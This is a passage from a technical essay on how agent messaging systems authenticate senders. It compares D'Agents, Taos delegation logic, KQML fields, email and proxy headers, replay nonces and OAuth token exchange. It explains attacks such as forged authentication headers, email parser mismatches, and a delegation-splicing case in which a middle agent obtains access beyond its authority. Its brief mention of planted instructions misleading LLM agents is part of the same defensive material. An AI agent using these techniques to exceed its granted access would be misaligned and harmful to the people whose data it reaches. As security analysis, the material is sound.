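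Hashes of a machine's software can add a detail to the status of the sending system, such as "running approved software at 09:10", but they don't identify the system's owner. They cover only what the machine loaded, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program may leave every hash unchanged. They also can't show that planted instructions have misled an agent built on a language model, because the software stays the same.

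Some newer processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's administrator can't read, and can produce evidence about that program alone. D'Agents lacked this sort of special hardware.

SPIRE also uses the word "attestation", but more loosely. According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, SPIRE verifies both the machine and the individual program. It checks the program using information from the operating system, so that check is only as trustworthy as the operating system.

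| Method | Fields it can fill | Can the recipient repeat the check later? |
|---|---|---|
| Local socket | Owner, if each has a separate account; same machine | No |
| Mutual TLS | Sending system; encryption, as far as the end of the connection | No |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE identity | Sending system; trust domain; run identifier, if each run has its own name | Only if the sender also signs the message |
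| HTTP Message Signature | Owner, system or run, depending on the key; intended recipient; expiry | Yes, while the key is available and trusted |
| Remote attestation | Software on the sending system | Yes, but the evidence describes a past moment |

### Old messages sent again

A signature does not protect against replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again. TLS stops an eavesdropper from doing this because it uses new keys for every connection and numbers the pieces of data within each one. (The exception is an optional feature that lets a client send data before the connection is fully set up.) But whoever controls a gateway that decrypts the traffic can copy the signed message and send it again over a new connection.

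Gray and colleagues proposed separate sequence numbers for each pair of servers. If the last message from a server was number 57, the recipient's server accepts number 58 and refuses a second 57. The number has to be in the signed part of the message, or Mallory could change it. This method needs very little memory, just one number for each server. It works less well when messages arrive out of order, or when a service runs on dozens of machines that would have to agree on the next number.

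Current designs mostly use nonces, which are random values that the sender includes in the signed part of a message and never reuses. Because nonces are random, machines can generate them without consulting one another. The recipient's server keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects any message that repeats one. It can't keep the list forever, so each signature also has an expiry time.

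The expiry time determines how long the server must store a nonce. Examples from Backman and colleagues and from Salowey and Sheffer use signatures that are valid for 300 seconds. If a signature is valid from 12:00:00 to 12:05:00, and the server allows for clocks being wrong by 30 seconds either way, the server might accept the message from 11:59:30 to 12:05:30 by its own clock, so it has to keep the nonce for up to 360 seconds. If it deleted the nonce at 12:03, Mallory could send the message again at 12:04 and it would seem new. After 12:05:30 the server can delete the nonce, because it would reject the message as expired.

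At 200 messages a second, the list would hold up to 200 × 360 = 72,000 nonces. Salowey and Sheffer recommend nonces of 96 random bits, so the list would take up at most 864,000 bytes. If signatures were valid for a day, the server would have to keep more than 17 million nonces, or just over 200 megabytes.

Nonces also have to be long enough that two honest senders don't pick the same one, because the server would reject the second message. The draft's minimum is 64 random bits. The chance that any two of 72,000 such nonces match is about 72,000² ÷ 2⁶⁵, or one in seven billion.

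The list is less useful if several servers share the work and each keeps its own list, because Mallory can send the copy to a server that hasn't seen the original. Salowey and Sheffer acknowledge this, but their draft makes the list optional and doesn't require servers to share it, because keeping the lists synchronised can be difficult. A payment service should probably have another safeguard. For instance, if each request names an invoice, the accounts system can be set to pay each invoice only once.

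A different recipient won't have the nonce on its list either, which is another reason to sign the intended recipient's name. The WIMSE draft requires the recipient to compare this name with the names in its own configuration, not with the request's unsigned host header, which an attacker could change to match. The comparison is exact, so an extra slash at the end makes it fail.

Short expiry times don't suit stored messages. If a signature lasts five minutes and the recipient is offline for two days, the signature will expire before anyone reads the message. The WIMSE draft covers only requests that get an immediate response. In the design by Qiu and colleagues, the receiving organisation's server checks the time limit when it accepts a message. An agent can then collect the message for as long as the server keeps it. The agent can recheck the signature at that point, but it has to rely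 on the server for evidence that the message arrived within the time limit.

### The other weaknesses of D'Agents

Gray and colleagues also complained that PGP was extremely slow, partly because D'Agents started it as a separate program each time. Programs now call a cryptographic library directly, and modern signature methods usually take well under a millisecond. Qiu and colleagues' whole system, with a server on each side, added about 2.7 milliseconds to a typical message compared with a direct connection. They measured this on one machine with connections already open, so the delay would be longer between real organisations, but still negligible for an agent that spends several seconds generating a reply.

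TLS supplied the session keys that D'Agents lacked. Both ends hold the same key, however, and Backman and colleagues note that a verifier that shares a key with the sender could produce a valid message itself. The recipient's server can use a session key to check that a message is genuine, but settling a later dispute over who wrote it requires a signature made with a private key.

Key distribution has improved the most, although somebody still has to decide which organisations to trust. A server that accepts certificates needs only the keys of a few authorities, whereas a D'Agents server needs the key of every user. SPIFFE delivers the authorities' keys automatically in trust bundles, including bundles for other organisations' trust domains, and treats a sender as untrusted if no bundle matches its domain. The Agent Transfer Protocol publishes each organisation's key in the Domain Name System,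 the internet's directory of names, and accepts a key only for addresses in the same domain.

These systems mostly identify programs and organisations. The link from the program to Alice usually exists only in the operator's records, so "owner: Alice, verified" may depend on the operator's honesty. D'Agents provided stronger evidence when an agent was on its home machine, because Alice's own key signed the message.

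The developers of D'Agents intended to turn on signatures by default, and leave encryption off, once they had replaced PGP. On the web, by contrast, encryption is now routine, but most requests have no signature from the sender. An operator who wants verified senders still has to set up signature verification and make sure it stays on. Backman and colleagues warn that developers may switch off verification while debugging, and that ordinary tests won't reveal this because genuine messages still get through. They recommend also testing with invalid signatures, which the verifier should reject.

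## Choosing how to carry the facts to the recipient

If Mallory can write where the recipient looks for the verifier's result, Mallory can fool the recipient even when the verifier checks the signature correctly. There are four main ways to get the result to the recipient. The verifier can hand over a record beside the message, as in D'Agents. The recipient can get a channel along with the message and ask the operating system who is at the other end. The message can contain security fields that the recipient checks for itself. Or a gateway can check the sender and write the result into the message's headers.

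### A record beside the message

In D'Agents, only the recipient's server can write the security vector, and the recipient has to trust that server anyway. The programmer has little to do. Gray and colleagues' sample search engine checks three things before it handles a query: that the sender is on the same machine, that the server has authenticated the owner, and that the owner is on the search engine's access list. If any check fails, the search engine returns an error and waits for the next query.

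Programmers can still make mistakes. In Tcl, an agent gets the vector only if its programmer adds an option to the command that collects the message. Without the option, the message arrives as usual, and nothing warns the programmer that the agent is ignoring the sender's identity. The Tcl code also picks out each fact by its position in a list, so a wrong position silently gives a different fact.

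The Java version is safer because the vector comes with every message and the program reads it through named methods. One of these methods, "isAgentAuth", sounds as if it tests whether the server authenticated the agent, but the sample uses it to test whether the sender is on the same machine.

The recipient is responsible for preserving the vector. An agent that saves a message's text without the vector loses the sender's identity. If it saves both in a file, anyone who can edit the file can change a "no" to a "yes" in the vector, because the vector is unsigned. A message store that only the server can write to would prevent such changes.

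### Asking who is at the other end

Taos was an operating system that researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, ran on their own workstations. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) develops the system's messaging interface in three versions.

| Version | What Receive returns | How the recipient learns who sent the message |
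|---|---|---|
| First | A principal and a message | It already has the principal |
| Second | A subchannel and a message | It calls GetPrin with the subchannel |
| Final | A channel and a message that contains identifiers | It calls GetPrin with the channel and an identifier |

In the first version, the sender calls Send with an address, a message and the principal it is speaking for. It has to name the principal because one program may be able to speak for several, such as Alice as an ordinary user and Alice as an administrator. The recipient calls Receive and gets the principal and the message. If it gets "Alice" and "delete report.txt", it can believe that a program entitled to speak for Alice made the request.

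This is close to what D'Agents does, but Wobber and colleagues rejected it because it "ties authentication and communication together too closely". In the second version, Receive returns the message and the channel it arrived on. The channel is secure, which in Taos means that every message on it comes from the same running program. A separate function, GetPrin, returns the principal that the channel speaks for.

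Separating the two jobs lets the authentication component work with any kind of secure channel, provided it can name the channel and trace it to a program. Authentication can also wait until the recipient needs it, so a recipient that treats all senders alike avoids the overhead.

A channel in the second version can speak for only one principal, so a program that acts for three people needs three channels. Taos created these with little overhead by dividing one secure channel into subchannels, but each message still had a single principal. Suppose a clean-up program needs a file server to delete one of Alice's files and two of Bob's. A single message would be more convenient, with a list of the three files and a matching list of the principals who authorised each deletion.

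In the final version, each principal that a program can speak for gets a number, called an authentication identifier. The sender puts these numbers in the message as ordinary data. For each file, the recipient passes the channel and one of the numbers to GetPrin.

Mallory can write a number in a message too, but it won't help. The steps after GetPrin show why:

1. The file server calls a function named Authenticate to turn the principal into a name.
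2. Its operating system contacts the sender's machine and asks for credentials for that channel and number.
3. The sender's machine looks up the number and checks that the program on that channel owns it.
4. If so, it returns signed certificates, and the file server's operating system checks them.

If Mallory copies Alice's number from another message, the lookup at step 3 fails because Mallory's program doesn't own that number. Taos also never reuses the numbers it gives to running programs, which avoids the problems that reused process numbers cause on Linux.

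The certificates take up more than a kilobyte, so fetching them on request requires less data than attaching them to every message. Taos then keeps the result for up to 30 minutes. On the hardware of the time, the first authenticated call to a server took 143 milliseconds, compared with roughly 5 milliseconds for a plain remote call, but later calls could use the saved result. Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used the system daily for a year, mostly through a shared file system.

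The prototype signed the certificates but not the requests, because encrypting in software was slow. Someone who could insert data into the network might therefore have forged a request, so the implementation didn't fully provide the secure channels that the design assumes.

Taos is simpler than D'Agents for the recipient's programmer. The remote-call system runs GetPrin automatically, and the programmer passes the principal and an access list to the function Check, which returns yes or no. The program never handles an unverified name accompanied by a mark that the programmer might forget to read.

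However, the recipient must also trust each sender's machine to report correctly which program owns which number. Taos made this dependence visible by including the machine in the sender's full name, something like "this workstation, acting for Bob", and had a formal logic for working out such names. But many existing programs could handle only simple names, so Taos shortened the full name to "Bob" for them.

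Stored messages are the main weakness. When a program ends, Taos removes it from the list of owners of its numbers. If the file server opens a message the next day, it may have no way to look up whom the number stood for. The file server therefore has to call Authenticate when the message arrives and save the name, which then needs the same protection as a D'Agents vector.

### Security fields in the message

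KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) was an early language for messages between agents. A KQML message begins with a word for its purpose, such as "tell" or "ask-all", followed by named fields such as :sender, :receiver and :content. The sender fills in the :sender field, so the field is no better evidence of who sent the message than the words "I am Alice's agent".

*Secret Agents* (Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, 1995) proposed extra fields to fix this. The most important, :auth-digest, contains a signature or a weaker equivalent made with a secret key that two agents share.

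Another pair of fields prevents replay. Each message contains a one-time identifier that the recipient expects and, in encrypted form, the identifier for the next message. To start the exchange, the recipient encrypts a random string so that only the right sender can decrypt it. The sender decrypts the string and returns it with the first identifier and, optionally, a new session key.

Under this proposal the recipient checks each message. An agent without cryptographic software can forward the message to a "trusted friend", another agent that checks it and reports the result. The friend needs the recipient's key to do this, so a dishonest friend could impersonate the recipient.

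The connection underneath an agent language can authenticate the sender, but Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu argue in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language* that agents can't leave security entirely to the lower layers. Agents may communicate over direct connections, the web or email, and may enclose one message in another, so they need security that doesn't depend on how a message travels. They also have to reason about security. For example, in what the paper calls "lazy authentication", an agent would ask for proof of identity only when it needed it.

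Rabi, Finin and colleagues add in a later proposal, *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language* (SKQML), that agents could then concentrate on their own security policies rather than on network details.

Both papers concede that lower layers can supply much of what they propose, so their proposals may duplicate work. If the connection has already authenticated the sender, a second check takes time and gives the recipient a second identity for the sender. A programmer has to decide what happens if the two identities disagree.

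The argument shows that the agent needs the results of authentication, but not that it has to do the cryptography itself. D'Agents delivers the results without that, and Taos even authenticates lazily, fetching credentials only on request. Enclosed messages are a much better reason for putting security information in the message. If a broker passes on Alice's request inside its own message, the connection identifies only the broker, but the recipient can still check Alice's signature.

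The replay protection doesn't work when a KQML broker chooses the recipient, because its one-time identifiers require the sender to know the recipient in advance. Finin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The fields also make the language bigger. The 1995 proposal adds seven fields and seven kinds of message. SKQML needs only three new kinds of message, because it identifies agents by their public keys and puts certificates in the content. Each agent works with a "security server agent" that checks certificates for it. To limit the number of servers, several agents can share one, but then they have to give it their secret keys, and anyone who broke into it could sign messages as any of them.

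An example in SKQML also shows how easily a programmer could check the wrong thing. A university's registration agent asks the accounts agent to confirm that a student called Sam George owes nothing, and encloses a certificate about him. The signature appears to cover the certificate but not the :sender field, so the accounts agent could verify the signature and still not know who sent the request.

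Signed fields survive storage better than anything in D'Agents or Taos because the evidence is part of the message. This advantage depends on the kind of key. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues recommend a session key that takes little computation to use and changes often, but a recipient that has discarded an old session key can't check the messages that relied on it.

### Headers that a gateway adds

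Most organisations put a gateway at the edge of their network so that not every program has to check signatures. The gateway checks each message and writes the result in a header, a named line at the top of the message. The programs behind the gateway only have to read that line.

Email works this way. The receiving mail server runs up to three checks on the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign:

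- Sender Policy Framework (SPF) compares the sending server's address with a list that the domain's owner publishes.
- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) verifies a signature made with the domain's key.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) tests whether the domain in the visible From line matches one that SPF or DKIM verified.

*Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines Authentication-Results, the standard header for authentication results. The header contains the name of the verifier, the methods it used and the result of each. That covers several fields of a good security vector, and the results are more detailed than yes or no. For DKIM, they include "pass", "fail", "none" and "temperror", which means a temporary problem such as a failed lookup.

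Kucherawy warns that an authentication "pass" doesn't make a message trustworthy. An attacker can register examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and correctly sign mail from it. A program that compares the domain with an access list will detect the difference, which a person may miss.

#### Why the gateway has to remove old headers

The Authentication-Results header usually has no signature, so a program that reads it has to assume that the gateway wrote it. But the sender of an email can write any header, including this one. Kucherawy therefore requires a mail server to delete any Authentication-Results header that names the server's own organisation as its source, unless another trusted server passed the message on directly.

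Suppose Mallory sends the invoice agent an email asking it to pay a new account. It contains these lines:

```
From: director@firm.example
Authentication-Results: firm.example; dmarc=pass
```

The firm's gateway runs its checks, and DMARC fails. If the gateway follows the rule, it deletes Mallory's result and adds its own at the top. The agent's software then gets:

```
Authentication-Results: firm.example; dmarc=fail
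From: director@firm.example
```

If the gateway doesn't delete anything, the software gets:

```
Authentication-Results: firm.example; dmarc=fail
From: director@firm.example
Authentication-Results: firm.example; dmarc=pass
```

Both results appear to come from the firm's gateway. Software that reads only the top line gets the right answer, but software that looks for a "pass" anywhere accepts Mallory as the director. Relying on the order is risky because some mail servers rearrange headers. If the email comes in through a backup server that runs no checks, Mallory's line is the only result.

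Kucherawy recommends that programs ignore the header by default. An administrator should enable its use only after confirming that the gateway removes forged headers, and each program's list of trusted verifiers should start empty.

The simplest policy for a gateway is to delete every such header that arrives from outside. A firm that pays another company to filter its mail may want to keep that company's results, so its gateway needs a list of exceptions that somebody has to keep up to date. Deleting a header can also invalidate a signature that covers it.

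#### The same problem on the web

Many web services have a similar arrangement. A proxy in front of the service handles the TLS connection, so only the proxy sees the client's certificate. *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* (Campbell and Bishop, 2023) defines a header in which the proxy passes the certificate to the service.

The service gets the whole certificate, so its programmer has to extract the name. Certificates aren't secret, and only the proxy verified that the client held the matching private key.

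The proxy therefore has to remove or overwrite any Client-Cert header in an incoming request, even when the client presents no certificate. If the proxy set the header only when there was a certificate and passed other requests on unchanged, Mallory could connect without a certificate, put Alice's certificate in a Client-Cert header, and appear to the service as Alice.

Campbell and Bishop point out that this mistake doesn't "fail safe". Ordinary tests don't reveal it, just as they don't reveal disabled signature verification, so an operator has to test with a forged header. The service must also accept the header only from the proxy, or Mallory could bypass the proxy by sending a request directly to the service.

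Proxies passed on certificates in their own headers before the standard, and some still do. Envoy used only its own header, x-forwarded-client-cert, according to a feature request from May, Envoy's *Support RFC 9440 (Client-Cert / Client-Cert-Chain) HTTP header fields* (2026). Different header names create another risk, because a proxy might remove the standard header but leave the one the service reads.

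#### Headers in stored messages

A header stays with a stored message because it is part of the text, but it is reliable only if the message has stayed inside the organisation. When somebody forwards an email as an attachment, the attachment can contain old or invented authentication results. Kucherawy advises programs to ignore results headers in attachments, and to remove them when saving an attached message separately.

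The gateway could sign the header to make it harder to forge, though by 2019 nobody had developed this because there was little demand. Kucherawy also suggests moving the results out of the message. Mail servers would pass them along as separate data that they accept only from one another, so an outsider would have nowhere to write a false result. D'Agents did essentially this in the 1990s.

### When two programs read the same message differently

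Removing forged headers doesn't help if the program that checks the sender and the program that uses the result identify different senders for the same message. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) looked for such mismatches in email.

They studied the email standards for ambiguous rules and wrote test messages that exploited each one. They first tried these messages on open-source mail software, to see how its parts interact, and then on 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, 10 of which were web interfaces. They counted an attack as successful if the server accepted the forged sender and the mail program displayed it as genuine.

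One of the attacks uses an unclosed parenthesis. There are several places to identify the sender of an email, including the name the sending server gives when it connects, the return address, and the From line that people see. Mallory connects from a server called attack.example, gives "(any@bank.example" as the return address, and writes a bank's email address in the From line.

1. The SPF component treats the text after the parenthesis as a comment, so it considers the return address empty. It checks the server's name instead. Mallory owns attack.example, so the result is "pass".
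2. The DMARC component gets the "pass" but treats the return address as an ordinary one, from bank.example.
3. It compares this domain with the From line, finds that they match, and accepts the email.

No component has verified bank.example, although each one completed its own check successfully.

Chen and colleagues found 18 types of attack. Attacks that exploited disagreements between components inside the mail server affected six of the 10 providers. Those that exploited disagreements between the server and the mail program affected all 10, as did replays of genuine signed messages with deceptive additions. At five providers, attackers could plant text in the results that one component passes to another, so carrying results as text was risky even inside the gateway.

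The researchers chose providers that ran all three checks, displayed the results and allowed test accounts, so the counts don't measure how common these faults were across all email. But the list included Gmail, Outlook and iCloud, which have more money and staff for security than most organisations.

At least one of these faults is gone, because the presentation that accompanied the study marks its main Gmail example as fixed.

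But researchers have kept finding new ones. *Forward Pass* (2023) suggests this is because the email community added the three checks piecemeal to an existing system, each against a slightly different threat, which makes it hard to work out how they behave together. *FakeBehalf* showed that nobody validates the Sender field, which names someone who sends mail on another person's behalf. Emails with a forged Sender field reached the inbox at every provider it tested.

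*Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack that relies on two servers disagreeing about where one email ends and the next begins. It found that the attack is more dangerous when many organisations share the same mail infrastructure. *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) reported critical bugs in how four major email services carry out DMARC checks.

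The best defence is to have one component identify the sender and pass on exactly the name it verified. The recipient should use that name and ignore any others in the message. For example, the invoice agent should compare its access list with the domain in the gateway's result, never with the From line. A record beside the message makes this easy because the name and its status arrive together, whereas a bare "pass" in a header leaves the recipient to work out whose identity passed.

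### Which design to use

| Design | Who can write the facts? | Whom must the recipient trust? | Do they survive storage? | What must the programmer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record beside the message (D'Agents) | The recipient's server | That server, and machines whose reports it accepts | Only if the recipient saves the record where others can't edit it | Collect the record and check it |
| Channel query (Taos) | The recipient's operating system, using credentials from the sender's machine | Both operating systems and the certificate authority | Not reliably after the sending program ends, unless the recipient saves the name | Call one function with an access list |
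| Fields in the message (KQML) | Anyone, but valid ones require the key | Whoever links keys to names, and any agent that does the checking | Yes, if the sender used a private key and the public key is still available | Check signatures and keep track of identifiers, or use another agent to do so |
| Gateway headers | The gateway, and also outsiders if it doesn't remove forgeries | The gateway and every server after it | The text does, but it is reliable only inside the organisation | Accept headers only from the gateway, and test with forged ones |

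When the sender and recipient are on the same machine, the best choice is a record beside the message. The program that delivers messages can get the sender's account from the operating system and put it in the record, where no outsider can write. The program should always include the record, so that a programmer has to discard it deliberately. Security fields in the message would add work but no protection, because the recipient already has to trust the machine.

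Within one organisation, a gateway should check messages from outside, and the internal message system should carry the results as a separate record. If existing software can carry only headers, the gateway has to remove any copies of the header from incoming messages, and each service should accept the header only over an authenticated connection from the gateway. A Taos-style channel query suits live requests between the organisation's own services, especially when one request combines the authority of several people, but not messages that wait in a queue.

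Strangers on the internet share neither an operating system nor a gateway, so the evidence has to travel in the message. The sender should sign the message, including the name of the intended recipient, as the KQML researchers' argument about enclosed messages suggests. The receiving organisation's verifier can check the signature so that the agent needn't. It can also discard any results that the stranger supplied, then pass the agent the message with a separate record of the check. The verifier should keep the original signed message so that it can be checked again later.

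## When a message passes through several machines or agents

A signature made with Alice's own key is strong evidence that a request came from her agent, but the agent can sign only where the key is stored. If the agent has moved to another machine or asked a second agent to act for it, the recipient has to rely on what the machines and agents in between report.

### The flag in D'Agents

When an agent in D'Agents first leaves home, its code and data are signed with its owner's key. On every later move, the machine it is leaving signs them instead and sets a flag showing whether that machine could authenticate the owner. The same applies to messages the agent sends while away from home. According to Gray and colleagues, the destination server accepts the owner's name only if the flag is "yes" and the server trusts the machine that set it.

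That machine may have relied on a flag too. If machine C trusts B and B trusts A, C will accept an owner whom only A has checked, even if C's administrator has never heard of A. Because trust is transitive, administrators have to choose carefully which machines to trust. Gray and colleagues expected machines under one administration to trust one another and no others, as those in Dartmouth's computer science department did.

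Suppose Alice's agent visits two machines in her department, then one outside it, and comes back.

| Move | Who signs | Flag | What the destination records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Lab 1 | Alice's key | Not needed | Owner: Alice, authenticated |
| Lab 1 to Lab 2 | Lab 1 | Yes | Owner: Alice, authenticated |
| Lab 2 to the outside machine | Lab 2 | Yes | Anonymous, because the outside machine doesn't trust Lab 2 |
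| Outside machine to Lab 1 | Outside machine | No | Anonymous, because Lab 1 doesn't trust the outside machine |
| Lab 1 to home | Lab 1 | No | Anonymous, because Lab 1 could not authenticate the owner |

The agent is still anonymous when it returns home, because the outside machine could have changed it while it was running there. If Lab 1 restored Alice's name, the outside machine could add an instruction to copy the sales records, and the returning agent would carry it out with all her rights. Keeping Alice's original signature with the agent wouldn't solve this, because the signature covers the agent as it left home, and an agent's data are supposed to change as it works.

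Suppose Alice wants quotes from five suppliers whose machines don't trust one another, and each gives her a discount only if it knows who she is. If she sends one agent to visit all five in turn, it arrives at the first with her signature but is anonymous at the other four. Her program therefore has to send a separate agent to each supplier, waiting for each result before sending the next. The five agents use Alice's own connection ten times, whereas a single touring agent would have used it twice, once to leave and once to return. This is a serious drawback in a system whose main attraction was saving network traffic.

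Gray and colleagues call this the most serious weakness of their authentication scheme, though they point out that many applications never leave a set of trusted machines and many others can work anonymously. They hoped for a partial remedy in which a server could always detect certain changes, such as changes to the agent's fixed code. The server could then give a returning agent more rights than a stranger but fewer than its owner. They had not built this by 1998.

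### How many machines can vouch for Alice

Inside the trust domain, the flag is accepted too readily. An intruder who controls any one machine there can write a message, name Alice as the owner, set the flag to "yes" and sign with the machine's genuine key, even if Alice's agent has never been on that machine.

Suppose 50 machines trust one another, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the rest. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The chance that at least one can vouch falsely for Alice, or for any other owner, is therefore

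1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

If only the three machines on the message's path could authenticate her, the chance would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

The least realistic assumption is that machines are compromised independently. Machines under one administration tend to run the same software and share passwords, so an intruder who gets into one can often get into others. At the extreme, where either all 50 machines are compromised or none are, the chance of a false voucher is only 1%, but an intruder who succeeds controls every machine.

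Under any of these assumptions, a D'Agents recipient is exposed to the whole domain, not just the path. To confine its exposure to the path, the recipient would need evidence that Alice herself had allowed particular machines to act for her.

### A logic for requests with several sources

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), which sets out the theory behind Taos, describes what such evidence should look like. A recipient should be able to learn that a request came from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than simply from "Abadi", because the machines along the way may deserve different amounts of trust.

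Their logic builds compound principals out of simple ones, such as people, machines and keys. It needs only a few expressions:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says S | A supports the statement S, which may be a claim or a request |
| A speaks for B | If A says something, the recipient can proceed as if B had said it |
| B quoting A | This principal says S whenever B says that A says S |
| B for A | B acting on A's behalf, with A's permission |
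| A as R | A acting in a limited role R, such as a machine running a particular operating system |

Quoting is weak evidence because anyone can quote anyone and, as Lampson and colleagues note, the quoter may be mistaken or lying. "B for A" is stronger because it also requires A's permission. B must also explicitly accept the role, since a request from "B for A" draws on the authority of both.

Two rules govern how authority moves:

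- **Handoff.** If A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.
- **Delegation.** If A says that "B quoting A" speaks for "B for A", then it does.

Both rules let A give away only A's own authority. In these terms, the D'Agents flag is only a quotation. The sending machine says that Alice's agent says "send me the records", and the recipient's administrator has decided in advance, without Alice's involvement, to trust that machine's statements about every owner.

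#### A worked example

Wobber and colleagues apply the logic to a user called Bob, who logs in to a workstation and sends a request, RQ, to a file server. The workstation consists of a machine, Vax4, and an operating system, OS.

Vax4 has a permanent private key that only its start-up firmware can use. When the machine starts, the firmware creates a new key for the workstation and signs a certificate for it. The operating system gets the new key but never the permanent one, so it can't pose as a different operating system on the same machine. (The prototype's hardware lacked suitable firmware, so Taos only imitated this step.)

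The file server starts with four statements:

1. The boot certificate: (Vax4's key as OS) says that the workstation's key speaks for (Vax4's key as OS).
2. The login certificate: Bob's key says that (the workstation's key quoting Bob's key) speaks for (the workstation's key for Bob's key).
3. The request: Bob's channel says RQ.
4. The channel certificate: (the workstation's key quoting Bob's key) says that Bob's channel speaks for (the workstation's key for Bob's key).

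It then reasons as follows:

5. By the delegation rule, statement 2 is true, and not just something Bob's key says. Statement 4 therefore counts as coming from (the workstation's key for Bob's key).
6. That principal has now said that Bob's channel speaks for it. By the handoff rule, the channel does. The request in statement 3 therefore becomes: (the workstation's key for Bob's key) says RQ.
7. By the handoff rule, statement 1 means that the workstation's key speaks for (Vax4's key as OS). The logic allows the server to replace part of a compound principal with something that part speaks for, so: ((Vax4's key as OS) for Bob's key) says RQ.
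8. A certification authority that the server trusts has signed statements linking the two remaining keys to the names Vax4 and Bob. Replacing the keys with the names gives the result:

**(Vax4 as OS) for Bob says RQ.**

D'Agents lacks statement 2. An intruder on another workstation can quote Bob, but has no certificate signed with Bob's key that gives that workstation permission to act for him. Only machines to which Bob has given authority, directly or through another machine, can make requests on his behalf. This reduces the exposure from the whole domain to roughly the three machines in the calculation. The certification authority is an extra risk, because whoever holds its key can link Bob's name to a false key.

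Bob's permission also expires. The workstation keeps his private key in memory only long enough to sign the login certificate. That certificate lasts for days but works only with a temporary session key, which the workstation discards when he logs out. After at most about 30 minutes, the workstation can no longer act for him.

#### What the longer name is worth

Suppose Bob's workstation hands part of the job to a second machine, Vax5, which contacts the file server. The request then comes from

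(Vax5 as OS) for ((Vax4 as OS) for Bob).

A D'Agents vector in the same situation would list Bob as the authenticated owner and Vax5 as the sending machine, but it would not mention Vax4. If an administrator finds out on Friday that an intruder has controlled Vax4 since Monday, they can use the compound names in the file server's log to identify which requests to review. With flat vectors, the administrator would have to suspect every request from any machine that trusted Vax4.

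The server can also use the extra detail to decide whether to grant a request. For example, its access list can allow Bob to read payroll files from a machine in the finance office but not from elsewhere. Because each decision rests on a formal proof, Lampson and colleagues suggest writing the proof into the audit log as a complete account of why the server granted access.

But compound names are harder to match against access lists. Lampson and colleagues had to restrict the form of names so an algorithm could always find a match reasonably quickly. Under their rules, an entry matches a request only if both have the same number of "for" steps. Permission for Bob working through one machine doesn't cover Bob working through two, so somebody has to anticipate how long the chains will be.

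Delegation was also slow on the hardware of the time. Setting up a delegation to a user on another machine took 671 milliseconds, and the first call that used the delegation took 276 milliseconds, about twice as long as an ordinary first call. These operations take negligible time on modern processors.

A more lasting concern is that a year of daily use is good evidence that names like "(Vax4 as OS) for Bob" work, but almost no evidence that longer names do. The file system that most Taos users depended on exercised every security feature Wobber and colleagues describe except general delegation, which produces names with several steps. Taos also shortened names to plain "Bob" for existing programs without checking whether the machines it dropped were trustworthy, though Wobber and colleagues say such a check would be easy to add.

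### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Today the same problem usually comes up with OAuth tokens. Suppose Alice asks a research agent for a sales summary, the research agent asks a report agent to prepare it, and the report agent queries the sales database. Trent (2026) argues in the blog post *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that the user's identity is usually lost after two steps, because the software in the middle contacts the next system with its own token. The database then receives only the report agent's identity, and has to give that agent access to every record that any of its users might need.

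*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) standardised a way to keep the user's identity when a request passes from one system to the next. A service sends the token it received to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and gets back a new one for the next system. It can submit two tokens, one for the person it is acting for and one for itself.

The result can take two forms. With *impersonation*, the new token names only Alice, so the database can't distinguish the agent from her. With *delegation*, it names both:

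```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "report-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "research-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" (actor) field names the agent acting now, and the field inside it names the previous one. This resembles "report agent for (research agent for Alice)", but it is weaker evidence. In Taos, each party that passes on authority signs a certificate recording that it did. Here the authorization server signs the whole token, and the inner field is history that the server may have copied from an earlier token.

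The standard therefore requires recipients to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". A recipient that follows this rule relies on roughly the same information that D'Agents provided, an owner and an immediate sender.

Jones and colleagues also let whoever installs the standard decide which parties should trust which, and the authorization server decides whether a token names both parties. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Alice's original token doesn't necessarily cancel those derived from it. In Taos, withdrawing a delegation disables everything derived from it within about 30 minutes.

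#### Mixing two chains

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, describes how an agent in the middle can abuse token exchange. Agent X has a genuine token that lets it act for Alice. It also obtains a credential for Agent N, which is supposed to work only for Bob. X submits both to the authorization server. The server finds each valid and issues a properly signed token in which N acts for Alice, with X as the previous actor. The standard doesn't require the server to check that the token and the credential belong together.

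In one of the write-up's examples, a report generator meant only for radiology images could access a cancer specialist's patient notes this way. Every name in the token belongs to a real, registered doctor or agent, so there is no obvious reason for the records system to reject the request.

The write-up is only partly right to describe the result as a chain that never happened. If N cooperated, X did pass Alice's authority to N, and the failure was that nobody checked whether X was allowed to. If X copied N's credential from a log, the token is more misleading, because investigators will blame an agent that took no part. The logic of Lampson and colleagues guards against this second case by requiring the delegate's explicit acceptance, which X couldn't produce without N's private key.

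The anonymous author did the research with help from Claude and Gemini, but the argument is easy to check against the standard. One proposed remedy is "may_act", an existing optional field that lists who may act for the user next, though it doesn't help if a listed agent is compromised. Another is a signed receipt for every step, which would bring OAuth much closer to Taos.

### One token for the whole journey

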